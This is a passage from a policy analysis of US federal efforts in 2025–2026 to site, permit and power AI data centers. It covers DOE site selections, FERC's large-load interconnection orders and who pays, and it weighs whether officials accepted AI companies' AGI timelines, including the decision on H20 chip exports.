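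The Department of Energy made the selections later than it had hoped. On 20 July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, picked the engineering contractor Amentum for the Savannah River site. NNSA (2026) described a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of power plants on the site, gas at first and nuclear later. Amentum had won only the right to negotiate a lease. It still needed permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals, and NNSA gave no opening date.

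The department announced a larger project at Paducah nine days later. The investment firm Brookfield is to develop a $100 billion, 1.8 GW data center on the site of a closed uranium enrichment plant, according to the Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026). NextEra Energy, a power company, will build 2 GW of gas plants and 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) estimates about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

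The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031. Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the data center when it announced the project, and state regulators had to approve an agreement on its electricity service. The department had warned developers about this kind of state approval in 2025.

The department had also announced a similar project in March 2026 at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio that was one of the original 16 locations but not one of the four. At Oak Ridge, the department was promoting two sites in October 2025, but by August 2026 it had shifted its focus to Ohio and Kentucky and was not accepting the proposals it had asked for, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

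The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, offered 12 sites of its own. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared these with 17 Energy Department sites and calculated the cost of powering a 1 GW data center at each. It found that nearly every federal site lacked enough existing generation for a data center of that size, and that the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as building the data center. Sites in the Southwest did best in most scenarios, which supports Anthropic's preference for the West.

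### Wetlands, lawsuits and Congress

In January 2026 the Army Corps renewed its nationwide permits, as it does every five years. It added data centers to the examples of commercial development that an existing permit covers, but didn't create a separate permit for them. The existing permit applies only if a project destroys no more than half an acre of wetlands or other waters. This helps a developer whose access road crosses a ditch, but does much less for one who wants to build across several hundred acres of wet ground. Developers of such large sites are the most likely to face the two-year wait that Brad Smith of Microsoft complained about.

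Exclusions have a similar limit. An agency can use one to avoid a long environmental study, but opponents can still argue in court that the project doesn't qualify. Courts have become less of an obstacle since May 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges should give agencies more freedom to decide how much a NEPA review must cover. Anthropic cited that ruling as a reason to expect faster reviews.

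Lawsuits are still a risk, because people can normally challenge a federal decision for up to six years. Trump's order encourages agencies to put large data centers into FAST-41, an existing federal program that publishes a timetable for every permit and cuts the period for lawsuits to two years. The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed 221 to 196 on 18 December 2025, would go further. It would narrow what agencies have to study under NEPA and give opponents only 150 days to sue. Even a quick vote in the Senate would have left agencies little time to apply the new rules before June 2026, when Anthropic wanted the reviews finished.

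Building on federal land doesn't remove local opposition either. RAND ran an exercise with 14 people from government and industry about a data center on a federally approved site. The participants found that lawsuits, infrastructure disputes and opposition from residents could still grow into a legal and political crisis. Residents who can't object through zoning may object in court instead.

### Against Anthropic's schedule

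| Step | Biden's date | Anthropic's date | Result at the Energy Department's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites chosen | February 2025 | December 2025 | Met in July 2025 |
| Developers chosen | June 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 at Savannah River and Paducah, seven months late |
| NEPA review of data centers as a class | Spring 2025 | June 2026 | Trump's order left it out |
| Reviews of individual sites | End of 2025 | June 2026 | Missed at Savannah River, where approvals were still to come in July 2026 |
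| Data centers finished | End of 2027 | Early 2028 | 2031 at Paducah, no date for Savannah River |

Choosing developers took the seven months from December 2025 to July 2026. NEPA exclusions can't speed up this step, which involves running a competition and comparing bids. Anthropic had included it in its schedule but gave it much less attention than the environmental reviews, and the first deadline slipped at this step.

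The Savannah River data center could still open in 2028 if everything goes well. Anthropic allowed six months between choosing a developer and finishing the reviews. Counting from July 2026, the reviews would finish in January 2027, and 18 to 24 months of construction would put the opening between July 2028 and January 2029. But Anthropic's schedule also allows about two years to build a gas plant after it gets its permits, so the data center might have to wait for power.

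Paducah is much further behind. Anthropic allowed a little over two years from choosing a developer to finishing the data center, but the department expects Paducah to take more than four. Its size may explain some of the difference, and parts of the campus may open before 2031. Faster permits alone are unlikely to make up three years, because Brookfield also needs customers and NextEra has to build what would be the largest gas-fired plant in Kentucky.

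Even if both projects had been on time, they would have provided 2.8 GW of data centers, less than 6% of the 50 GW that Anthropic wanted by 2028 and not enough for one of its 5 GW training runs.

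## Grid connections, transmission lines and emergency powers

A developer with permits to build a data center still has to secure electricity for it. Anthropic expected its very large training sites to need at least some power from the grid, because developers would struggle to build 5 GW of power plants next to a data center by 2028. It noted that even the largest American nuclear plants produce no more than about 4.5 GW.

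### Three stages of waiting

Anthropic divided connecting a power plant to the grid into three stages. The application first waits in a queue. Engineers then study whether the grid would stay reliable with the new plant, for instance whether one line would overload if another failed. If they find a weak point, someone has to build an upgrade, such as a new transformer, before the plant can run at full power.

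All this usually takes four to six years, and Anthropic wanted to cut it to two or three. A plant that applied in July 2025, when Anthropic published its report, would connect between mid-2029 and mid-2031 at the usual pace, or between mid-2027 and mid-2028 at the faster one. The reform would have had to work almost immediately to supply a training run in 2028.

Anthropic suggested that utilities study projects in batches, automate the reliability tests, auction places in the queue and give priority to projects that matter for national security. Batches and automation could shorten the wait for everyone. Auctions and priority would mostly change who waits, since moving one project up the queue moves another down. None of the four would do much about the third stage. American-made transformers take about three years to arrive, so waiting for just one could use up all the time Anthropic allowed.

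These times are for power plants. A data center that wants to buy electricity from the grid goes through a separate process, which varies between utilities, and applications for projects that will never be built often delay it. A developer with one 1 GW project can apply to five utilities to see which is fastest, and the utilities may then plan for 5 GW between them. In a statement attached to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), commissioner David Rosner complained that current rules encourage developers to shop around like this. The same order cites a forecast from ComEd, the Chicago utility, of 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, up from 5 GW in its forecast a year earlier, but it's hard to know how much of an increase like that is real.

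### Connecting sooner by using less

A grid has to be big enough for its busiest hours, so for most of the year it has capacity to spare. Suppose a region's lines can carry 10 GW, and customers use up to 9.5 GW on the hottest afternoons but less than 9 GW in all but 50 hours of the year. A 1 GW data center can't connect on ordinary terms without new lines. If it agrees to halve its demand during those 50 hours, it can connect without them. It gives up

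50 hours × 0.5 GW = 25 gigawatt-hours,

which is about 0.3% of the 8,760 it could use in a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted utilities to connect these customers sooner. In his October 2025 letter, Lehane recommended a Texas approach called "Connect and Manage". Under this approach, the grid operator connects new projects before finishing all the upgrades, as long as the projects can cut back when the grid nears its limits.

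For a company that expects AGI within a few years, starting two years earlier is well worth losing 0.3% of its computing. This arrangement suits training better than inference, because a developer can pause a training run and resume it later, while users expect immediate answers. But it works only if the data center actually cuts its power use. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, called voluntary cuts by data centers "regulatory fiction", according to Latitude Media's *What's in FERC's large load interconnection docket*.

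OpenAI became less definite about how flexible its data centers would be. In October 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that they "are designed to be curtailable". Six weeks later, in comments to FERC, OpenAI (2025) wrote that AI data centers "could" support the grid in emergencies, and that it wanted to make its sites flexible "where possible".

### Building the lines

American developers built 55 miles of high-voltage lines in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 a year in 2010–2014. Anthropic blamed state approvals for much of the delay and proposed avoiding them by using the Energy Department's power to become a partner in a private company's transmission line. States can't regulate the federal government unless Congress lets them, and Anthropic read the Energy Policy Act of 2005 as not giving them that permission. On that reading, the department could approve the line instead of the states.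 Anthropic wanted the department to do this for short lines of several dozen miles, within one state, that would connect training sites to power plants.

The department accepted this legal theory in 2016, when it agreed to take part in a project to build a long transmission line from Oklahoma to Tennessee. The partnership ended two years later with no line built. A short line is easier to build, but the precedent shows that avoiding state regulators isn't enough by itself.

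OpenAI proposed a National Transmission Highway Act, which it compared to the 1956 law that paid for the interstate highways. The act would simplify planning, permitting and financing for power lines, gas pipelines and fiber-optic cables, but Congress would have to pass it first. OpenAI's Chris Lehane noted that one Midwestern power line, Cardinal-Hickory Creek, took 13 years to complete. Even if a new law halved that time, a line begun in 2026 would miss OpenAI's 2030 deadline. By October 2025, Lehane was asking mostly for existing federal loans and grants, along with stronger authority for FERC to approve lines when states don't.

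### Compulsory orders

The companies wanted the president to use two of his powers under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Title I lets him require suppliers to fill certain orders first, and Title III lets him pay to expand factories. OpenAI wanted priority for turbines and transformers under the act, and Lehane asked for Title III money for manufacturers of grid equipment.

A priority order takes effect quickly, but it doesn't increase the supply of transformers. If a factory makes 100 a year and AI developers get the first 20, a town that needs to replace one has to wait longer. Expanding the factory would help both, but it would take years.

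Anthropic proposed applying Title I to the grid connection itself. It reasoned that the act covers services as well as goods, and that connecting a customer or a power plant is a service. Anthropic called this a last resort for frontier training sites that could not get a connection any other way. It thought that announcing a requirement well in advance would push utilities to work faster. But an order can't speed up a utility that is waiting for a transformer, so Anthropic's proposal would probably have needed OpenAI's as well.

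Anthropic's other option was section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a sudden increase in demand. The secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days, or about eight times in two years. Few lenders would want to finance a $100 billion data center that depended on those renewals.

### The Energy Department turns to FERC

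The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more cautious. It recommended keeping power plants from closing too early, getting more out of existing lines, prioritizing connections for plants that can run on demand, and changing market rules so that investors build what the grid needs. It also suggested exploring ways for large customers to manage their consumption at critical times, which is close to what both companies had requested. It did not propose compulsory connections or a target in gigawatts.

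Energy Secretary Chris Wright took the more important step on 23 October 2025, when he directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large electricity users to the transmission system. FERC already regulated how power plants connect, but it had left large users to the states. Wright asked for a final decision by 30 April 2026, according to JD Supra's *FERC Invites Comments* (2025). The secretary can propose a rule to FERC, but the commissioners decide independently whether to adopt it. Bloomberg Law's *US Energy Regulator to Soon Make Data Center Connection Decision* (2026) described the request as highly unusual and reported that it raised questions about the commission's independence.

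Lehane welcomed the proposal in his letter to OSTP four days later. The letter came too late to have prompted the proposal, but OpenAI's earlier lobbying might have helped. According to FERC's summary, Wright argued that electricity demand was growing faster than at any time in two decades, mostly because of data centers and other large users. His argument was about customers who were already applying for power.

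### What the companies told FERC

FERC received nearly 200 comments by its first deadline in November. Latitude Media reports that OpenAI asked for a "national interest" designation that would require grid operators to fast-track connections for projects above 250 MW. OpenAI's six announced Stargate sites averaged more than 1 GW each, so a typical one would have qualified, while a smaller competitor's data center might not have.

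The other large companies were less enthusiastic about federal control. Meta warned that a single, rigid national rule could slow connections, and cited the Action Plan in support. Amazon thanked the department for starting the discussion in a way that respected "jurisdictional boundaries". OpenAI wanted customers who can cut back their power use to go first, but Meta opposed reserving the faster process for them because many data centers can tolerate very little downtime.

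Google asked for studies lasting no more than 90 days when a data center and a power plant connect at the same point. It argued that a 500 MW data center next to a 500 MW plant draws nothing from the grid. Utilities replied that the plant will sometimes break down, and the data center will then draw all 500 MW from the grid at once. The utilities are right about the worst case, so Google's approach is safe only if the data center shuts down along with its plant or the grid has 500 MW to spare at that moment.

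In its December reply, OpenAI justified reform by citing China's 429 GW of new capacity, American manufacturing and the benefits of flexible data centers. It gave no date for AGI but predicted that the cost of AI would "converge to the cost of energy", meaning electricity would eventually account for most of the expense. If so, countries with cheap, plentiful power will have cheap AI regardless of when AGI arrives.

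One commenter did connect the rules to what AI can do. After FERC promised a decision, IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* listed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, among three recent developments that strengthened the case for acting. IFP cited an existing model rather than a forecast.

### Six orders instead of a rule

FERC missed Wright's deadline. On 16 April, it promised in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) to act by the end of June. On 18 June, it issued six orders, one for each regional grid operator under its authority. It gave each operator 60 days either to explain why its existing rules were fair and adequate for large users or to say how it would change them.

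| | Energy Department's proposal | OpenAI's comments | FERC's order to PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | National rule | Federal fast track | Rules written by the grid operator |
| Size of user | Above 20 MW | Above 250 MW for the fast track | 50 MW or more, as a suggestion |
| Users who can cut back | Faster study | Priority over other users | New types of service |
| Cost of grid upgrades | Large users pay in full | Charges based on how much power a user may draw | Agreements to protect other customers |

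Laura Swett, FERC's chairman, defended separate orders as faster than a national rule. A national rule requires a proposal, a final version, appeals and then rounds of filings by every company it covers. FERC began work on its last big rule for connecting power plants in July 2021, and companies were still completing their filings in June 2026. The law firm Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) adds that similar case-by-case proceedings have limited the risk of lawsuits. But the orders cover only the six regions, which account for nearly two-thirds of the demand subject to FERC's rates, and leave out most of the Southeast.

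In the PJM order, FERC wanted grid operators to study requests from large users within 60 to 90 days. It suggested application fees and financial commitments that increase at each stage, which would make it expensive to apply in several places at once. It also told operators to consider technologies that get more out of existing lines, and to explain any decision not to use them. This was a weaker version of Anthropic's request that FERC make utilities install such equipment.

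FERC defined a large user by size and voltage, not national importance. Its main figure for PJM was a forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. The AI companies' expectations may have influenced this number indirectly, because a grid operator's forecast includes the data centers that companies say they will build. The forecast doesn't distinguish between a company that orders 1 GW because it expects AGI in 2028 and one that orders it because it has a lot of customers.

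David LaCerte, another commissioner, warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators failed to (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

### The grid operators' answers

FERC let grid operators request up to 90 extra days, which moved the last possible deadline to mid-November. PJM and several others filed their proposals on 16 November, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). All six operators had filed by December, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

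PJM proposed to study data centers and power plants together in a single 12-month process, which it expects to be twice as fast as the current one. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027, and expects to open the first application window in late November 2027. The first studies would finish in late 2028 at the earliest, followed by construction of any upgrades. The reform may help a great deal with data centers in 2030, but it will be too late for Anthropic's 2028 training run.

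Customers who agree to cut their power use when told to could connect earlier, as both AI companies wanted. PJM would require them to reduce demand within five minutes of an instruction. They would lose the service for 120 days after one failure and permanently after a second. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already offers a temporary service of up to seven years for users who can cut back. It now wants to add another that needs no new lines but cuts customers off completely whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour, or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That threshold is low, so a data center on this service would probably have to shut down often.

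New England's grid operator would go further and require large users who want uninterrupted service to bring new power supply with them. As of December 2026, FERC had not yet ruled on these proposals.

### How the government used its emergency powers

The Energy Department had long used section 202(c) in emergencies such as heat waves and winter storms. In May 2025, two months before Anthropic suggested using it to connect AI training sites, the department ordered the owners of the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and the Eddystone gas and oil plant in Pennsylvania to continue running units they were about to close. It cited the risk of electricity shortages and later renewed both orders.

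In an April 2025 order on grid reliability, President Trump attributed rising electricity demand partly to AI data centers and partly to manufacturing. Keeping an old power plant open leaves more power for everyone in the region to share, but it doesn't connect a new data center to the grid.

In January 2026 the department used the same power in almost the opposite way from what Anthropic had proposed. As a winter storm approached, it authorized the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers, so that the data centers would draw less electricity from the grid.

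President Trump also used the Defense Production Act for energy. In May 2025 he told the Energy Department to seek agreements under the act with nuclear companies on obtaining reactor fuel, citing the country's dependence on foreign uranium. Fuel is useful for the reactors that Google and Amazon wanted, but it doesn't help data centers that are waiting for transformers.

### Who pays

A large data center can raise other people's electricity bills in three ways. The utility may charge all its customers for the lines and substations that the data center needs. The data center may close early or never open, leaving other customers to pay for equipment built for it. If demand grows faster than supply, electricity prices rise for everyone.

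FERC's orders deal mostly with grid connections and transmission lines. FERC wants large users to sign cost recovery agreements, which would require a developer to pay for lines built for its data center even if the data center never opens. Suppose a utility with one million customers spends $500 million on lines for a data center that never opens. Without an agreement, each customer could owe an average of $500, plus the utility's financing costs.

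The Southwest Power Pool instead proposed a cap on how much customers across the region would pay for upgrades. They would pay up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, and the data center would pay the rest. Above 50 MW, the $25 million limit is the lower of the two, so a 1 GW data center with one connection point would get no more help than a 50 MW one.

Companies disagreed about how to pay for grid upgrades. Latitude Media reports that Microsoft was willing to pay upfront but wanted to be repaid over time, since other customers also benefit from a stronger grid. Utilities preferred to spread the cost among all customers. They have a financial reason to do so, because a utility earns a return on lines it pays for but not on lines a data center buys for it.

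The third kind of cost may be the largest. PJM pays power plants to promise that they'll be available in future years, and its auction in July 2026 fell 6,831 MW short of what it needed. It proposed a special purchase to fill the gap, with commitments of up to 15 years. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) gives the maximum average price as $555 per megawatt per day, so the most it could cost is

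6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.4 billion a year.

In January the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for charging such costs to suppliers of new data centers that hadn't arranged their own power or agreed to cut back their use. PJM instead proposed dividing the cost among local areas according to their growth in demand. FERC wasn't convinced this was fair, and in September it suspended the purchase until February 2027. The new plants don't have to be running until the 2032/2033 delivery year, so the shortage could last for years.

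It's less clear how much data centers had already raised bills. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) told FERC in December that residential prices had risen 13% since the start of the year, three times the general rate of inflation. On the same day, OpenAI cited research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showing that growth in a state's electricity use had tended to lower its average prices through 2024. Both claims can be true, because more customers help pay for a grid that has room for them, as Google had argued, but raise prices once the region runs short of power plants. OpenAI's evidence ends before PJM's recent shortfalls. The 13% rise doesn't by itself show that data centers raised bills, because fuel prices and storm repairs also affect them.

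The companies responded to the complaints with promises. In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to cover the price increases its data centers cause, which includes the third kind of cost. This pledge is generous but hard to verify, because someone has to estimate what prices would have been without the data centers. In March, the White House announced a pledge by OpenAI and other large technology companies to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. Rosner cited the March pledge in June, when he wrote that cost recovery agreements would help ensure that data centers honor their commitments. A contract protects households better than a pledge because a utility can enforce a contract in court.

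### Where state control begins

FERC can decide how grid operators study a data center's request for transmission and what they charge for interstate transmission. States decide what a data center pays its local utility, which companies may sell it electricity and where developers may build it. States also decide how to divide FERC-approved transmission costs among households and businesses, so a federal agreement alone doesn't determine anyone's bill.

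The national association of state utility regulators opposed Wright's proposal because it feared losing the ability to protect households. In June FERC mostly avoided that dispute. It claimed authority over the study process, promised not to intrude on retail service and deferred other questions about its jurisdiction.

In October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large users without matching new generation before other customers when power ran short. FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that Rosner thought data centers without critical functions should lose power first in an emergency, but said state regulators had to write that rule.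 So a grid operator can offer a data center an earlier connection in exchange for voluntary cuts, but it can't simply make all data centers lose power first.

Regulators in more than half the states have already adopted special rates for large electricity users, according to Rosner. Texas went further in August 2026 and paused grid approvals for data centers. FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid because wholesale sales there don't count as interstate commerce, and none of FERC's six orders applies to that grid. OpenAI had chosen Texas for its first Stargate campus and had cited the state's way of connecting large users as a model for the country.

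## Whether federal officials accepted the AGI timelines

By October 2026 the federal government had offered land for data centers, told agencies to shorten their environmental reviews and pressed grid operators to connect large users faster. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for all of this, as well as national targets in gigawatts, which the government did not set.

Officials could want faster permits without believing that AGI was close, so the reasons they gave are better evidence of what they believed than their support for faster permits. Their response to Anthropic's other requests is also better evidence, because Anthropic based those requests on the same forecast as its request for power.

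### The reasons in the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, also gives no arrival date for any kind of AI and sets no target in gigawatts. The White House used the phrase "the most powerful AI systems" only to compare systems with one another. President Trump's orders of January and July 2025, on AI leadership and data-center permits, don't mention AGI either. The 100 MW figure in the permitting order is the size above which a data center qualifies for help.

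The plan's infrastructure chapter opens by claiming that AI requires "vastly greater energy generation than we have today". It adds that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The stagnation claim is imprecise, since American generating capacity has roughly doubled since 1980, but China's has certainly grown much faster. Neither company's own comparison with China is a likely source, because Anthropic published its comparison only two days before the plan and OpenAI first wrote about an "electron gap" after the plan came out.

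OSTP head Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto czar David Sacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the plan's introduction. They described a race for global dominance, like the space race, in which whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" sets the world's standards and gains economic and military benefits. In a statement released by the White House (2025), Rubio added that the world should continue to run on American technology. A country could win the race they described without being the first to build AGI.

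The officials did predict that AI would bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, but they gave no date and wrote that AI would complement workers rather than replace them. The claim about workers is hard to reconcile with a system that matches Nobel Prize winners and can work alone for weeks. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House wrote that the bottleneck was not necessarily the available models but the slow adoption of AI, especially by large, established organizations, which a 5 GW training site would not speed up.

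The passage closest to Anthropic's forecast is in the chapter on international security, where the White House warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists this section first. The warning shows that the White House took rapid progress seriously, but it didn't connect that progress to electricity. The warning also doesn't mean it accepted Anthropic's forecast, because a model could help someone make a weapon long before it could do most office work.

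Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that the plan "conspicuously avoids" discussing AGI, and quoted a critic who called it a missed opportunity to address the risk of losing control of AI. AEI, a conservative think tank, complained that the plan didn't engage with the problems of governing AGI or superintelligence. Leaving out the term doesn't prove that officials rejected the timelines. A drafter who expected AGI in 2028 might have avoided the word because people disagree about what it means, or because a colleague disliked it.

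### What officials said about AGI

At least two of those colleagues did dislike it. On 9 August 2025, 17 days after the plan came out and two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. He was attacking the idea of a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI improves itself so quickly that no competitor can catch up. In the full post, reproduced in the blog entry *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), he noted that the leading models perform about equally well, keep overtaking each other and are becoming more specialized. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", though he allowed that the situation could change.

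Sacks's evidence counts against one company pulling far ahead of the others. It has much less bearing on when AGI will arrive, since five companies could all reach it in 2027 within a few months of each other. Sacks also objected that AI can't set its own objectives, but Anthropic defined powerful AI as working on assigned tasks like a very capable employee, so it wouldn't need to. His better objection was that people still had to prompt models heavily and check their work, which was true of most uses in 2025.

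Sacks could reject AGI without rejecting the companies' power figures. He was pleased that five major American companies were competing at the frontier, although Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, found it unclear which five he meant. Anthropic's 50 GW figure also assumed four or five leading developers, so someone who wanted all of them to keep competing could accept that total even if they thought AGI was a fantasy.

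Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was blunter. After the release of GPT-5, he wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". This clearly shows what Krishnan believed, but one disappointing model isn't enough to disprove imminent AGI, and GPT-5 was better than its reception suggested.

In September he said the race was instead about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring it by the number of tokens that each country's systems process, which would be very difficult in China's case. A race for market share also takes a lot of electricity, mostly for inference, but it has no end point, so the power doesn't have to be ready by a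 particular year.

Kratsios, whose office had received the companies' forecasts, preferred to talk about existing technology. According to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, he told a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers that he had come to discuss technologies ready for use, not merely their future potential. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race the next Manhattan Project in April 2025. That suggests a race to build a weapon before an enemy does, but Wright attached no date to the comparison. When he asked FERC to act in October, he based his argument on growing demand.

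Other people in and around the government were more receptive. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Cowan recounts in *The Soldier's Servant* that the commission wanted the program to have the Defense Department's highest priority rating, which puts a contract ahead of every other order a supplier has. The commission was proposing to pursue AGI with one of the legal tools that OpenAI and Anthropic later requested, but it can only make recommendations.

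Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks it influenced the government, and writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that many of its talking points resonated in Washington. They may have resonated in private, but the Action Plan contains nothing like the scenario's timeline, and by August Sacks and Krishnan were publicly dismissing the idea.

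Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, was the official who came closest to accepting a short timeline. In March 2025, after leaving the government, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years, probably during Trump's presidency, although he disliked the term AGI. Biden's order aimed to have data centers running by the end of 2027, but it doesn't give AGI as the reason. If other Biden officials shared Buchanan's view, that might explain the date.

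### Anthropic's claim of influence

On the day the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" its March submission. The word could mean that the government took ideas from Anthropic or only that the two agreed, and Anthropic's own examples are mixed.

One of Anthropic's examples isn't in the plan. Anthropic credited the plan with directing the White House budget office to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles to federal AI adoption", but that wording comes from Anthropic's own submission. The plan gives the budget office smaller jobs in this area, such as helping to create a list of AI products that agencies can easily buy. Another example matches only loosely. Anthropic had asked for a review of the rules that slow the government's own use of AI, while the plan called for public comments on federal rules that hold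 back AI in general.

Anthropic didn't list two closer matches. It had proposed giving every government worker an AI-powered assistant, and the plan told agencies to provide advanced language models to every employee whose work could benefit. It had also wanted foreign AI development to be a top intelligence priority, and the plan told agencies to prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier projects. The intelligence proposal is better evidence because it is more distinctive, whereas most of the submissions that Just Security compared complained about slow AI adoption in government.

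Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser who worked on the plan, thanked the thousands of people who had sent comments and called their input "essential". He may have just been polite, but he was in a position to know, so the comments probably did shape the plan, and Anthropic's may have been among the more useful ones. His remark is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the energy provisions, because most of its permitting ideas had already been in Biden's order six months earlier.

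### Other explanations for the energy policy

Trump's energy agenda also predates the comments. Anthropic's letter commended the administration for making energy supply "a Day 1 priority". By July the White House could list a new National Energy Dominance Council and changes to NEPA rules across almost every relevant agency. The officials who introduced the plan promised to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma" and summed up their energy policy as "Build, Baby, Build!", a variation on Trump's campaign slogan "Drill, baby, drill".

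This agenda explains the details of the policy better than an AGI deadline does. A government that needed power by 2028 would favor whatever is quickest to build, and on Anthropic's schedule only solar farms would be ready in time. The plan instead favors plants that can run on demand, along with new kinds of geothermal, nuclear and fusion plants, although no fusion plant had ever supplied a grid.

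Rivalry with China explains the urgency. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the policy as an attempt to keep American supremacy over China, based on national security. Cowan traces the military interest to 2021, when a commission created by Congress wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready to use AI by 2025. In October 2024, President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security counted energy as part of the AI supply chain. Cowan concludes that the government regards data centers as military technology. That goes too far as a summary of the Action Plan, which also promises new medicines and well-paid jobs. Still, these military plans don't depend on AGI either.

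Many others made the same requests as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had asked for faster permits without giving an AGI date. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also brought up AGI. It cited the unique nature of AGI, competition with China and barriers to adoption as the three considerations behind its recommendations, and its first recommendation concerned energy and computing. If an official did come to believe in AGI during those months, someone other than OpenAI or Anthropic may have persuaded him.

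Finally, some officials wanted faster AI development for its own sake. Fortune (2025) called Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios the leading "accelerationists" in Washington, meaning they favored rapid AI development with minimal regulation. People with that view want faster permits regardless of when AGI will arrive.

### What happened to Anthropic's other requests

Anthropic argued that if powerful AI arrived by 2027, as it forecast, the country would need more electricity, and the government would also have to test the models for dangerous abilities, help protect them from theft and keep advanced chips away from China. An official who accepted the forecast would have a strong reason to act on all four.

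| Anthropic's request, March 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute and test powerful models | Tests by the renamed institute, with developers' cooperation | Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early testing in May 2026 |
| Require tests if there is evidence of critical security risks | No requirement | Voluntary accord in September 2026 |
| Security standards for AI data centers | Standards for highly secure data centers, mainly for military and intelligence use | Partly adopted in the plan |
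| Share intelligence on threats with AI companies | Work with developers against hackers and insiders | Partly adopted in the plan |
| Better enforcement of chip export controls | New enforcement effort, chips that report their location | Adopted in the plan |
| Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Not mentioned | Restricted in April 2025, allowed again in July |

The administration made fun of safety but still gave testing a fair amount of support. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said its standards would no longer limit innovators. A month later, the plan gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for security risks. Anthropic welcomed this but was disappointed that the plan did so little to make developers report publicly on their safety tests.

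The best evidence of whether officials accepted the timelines is their decision about the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China. The H20 has less raw computing power than the best American chips, but very fast memory. A chip rereads a model's weights from memory for each token the model writes, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can write. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, so a model with 80 gigabytes of weights can write at most about 50 tokens per second for one user. Anthropic argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory and that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, was struggling to produce enough chips of any kind.

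Krishnan answered that selling American chips in China takes revenue from Huawei and so slows its progress. Both arguments may be correct, but Chinese developers can use an H20 as soon as it arrives, while Huawei's lost revenue leads to worse chips only years later. The immediate help to Chinese developers therefore matters much more if powerful AI arrives in late 2026 or 2027, but weakening Huawei could easily be worth giving them that help if AGI is decades away.

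So the right decision on the H20, unlike the one on faster permits, depends heavily on the AGI timeline. The government allowed the sales, which makes sense if AGI is far off, and required chipmakers to give it a share of their revenue from sales to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Officials may have had other motives, such as trade negotiations, but it's hard to believe they would have allowed these sales to the main US competitor if they expected AGI within two years.

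### The critics of AGI claims

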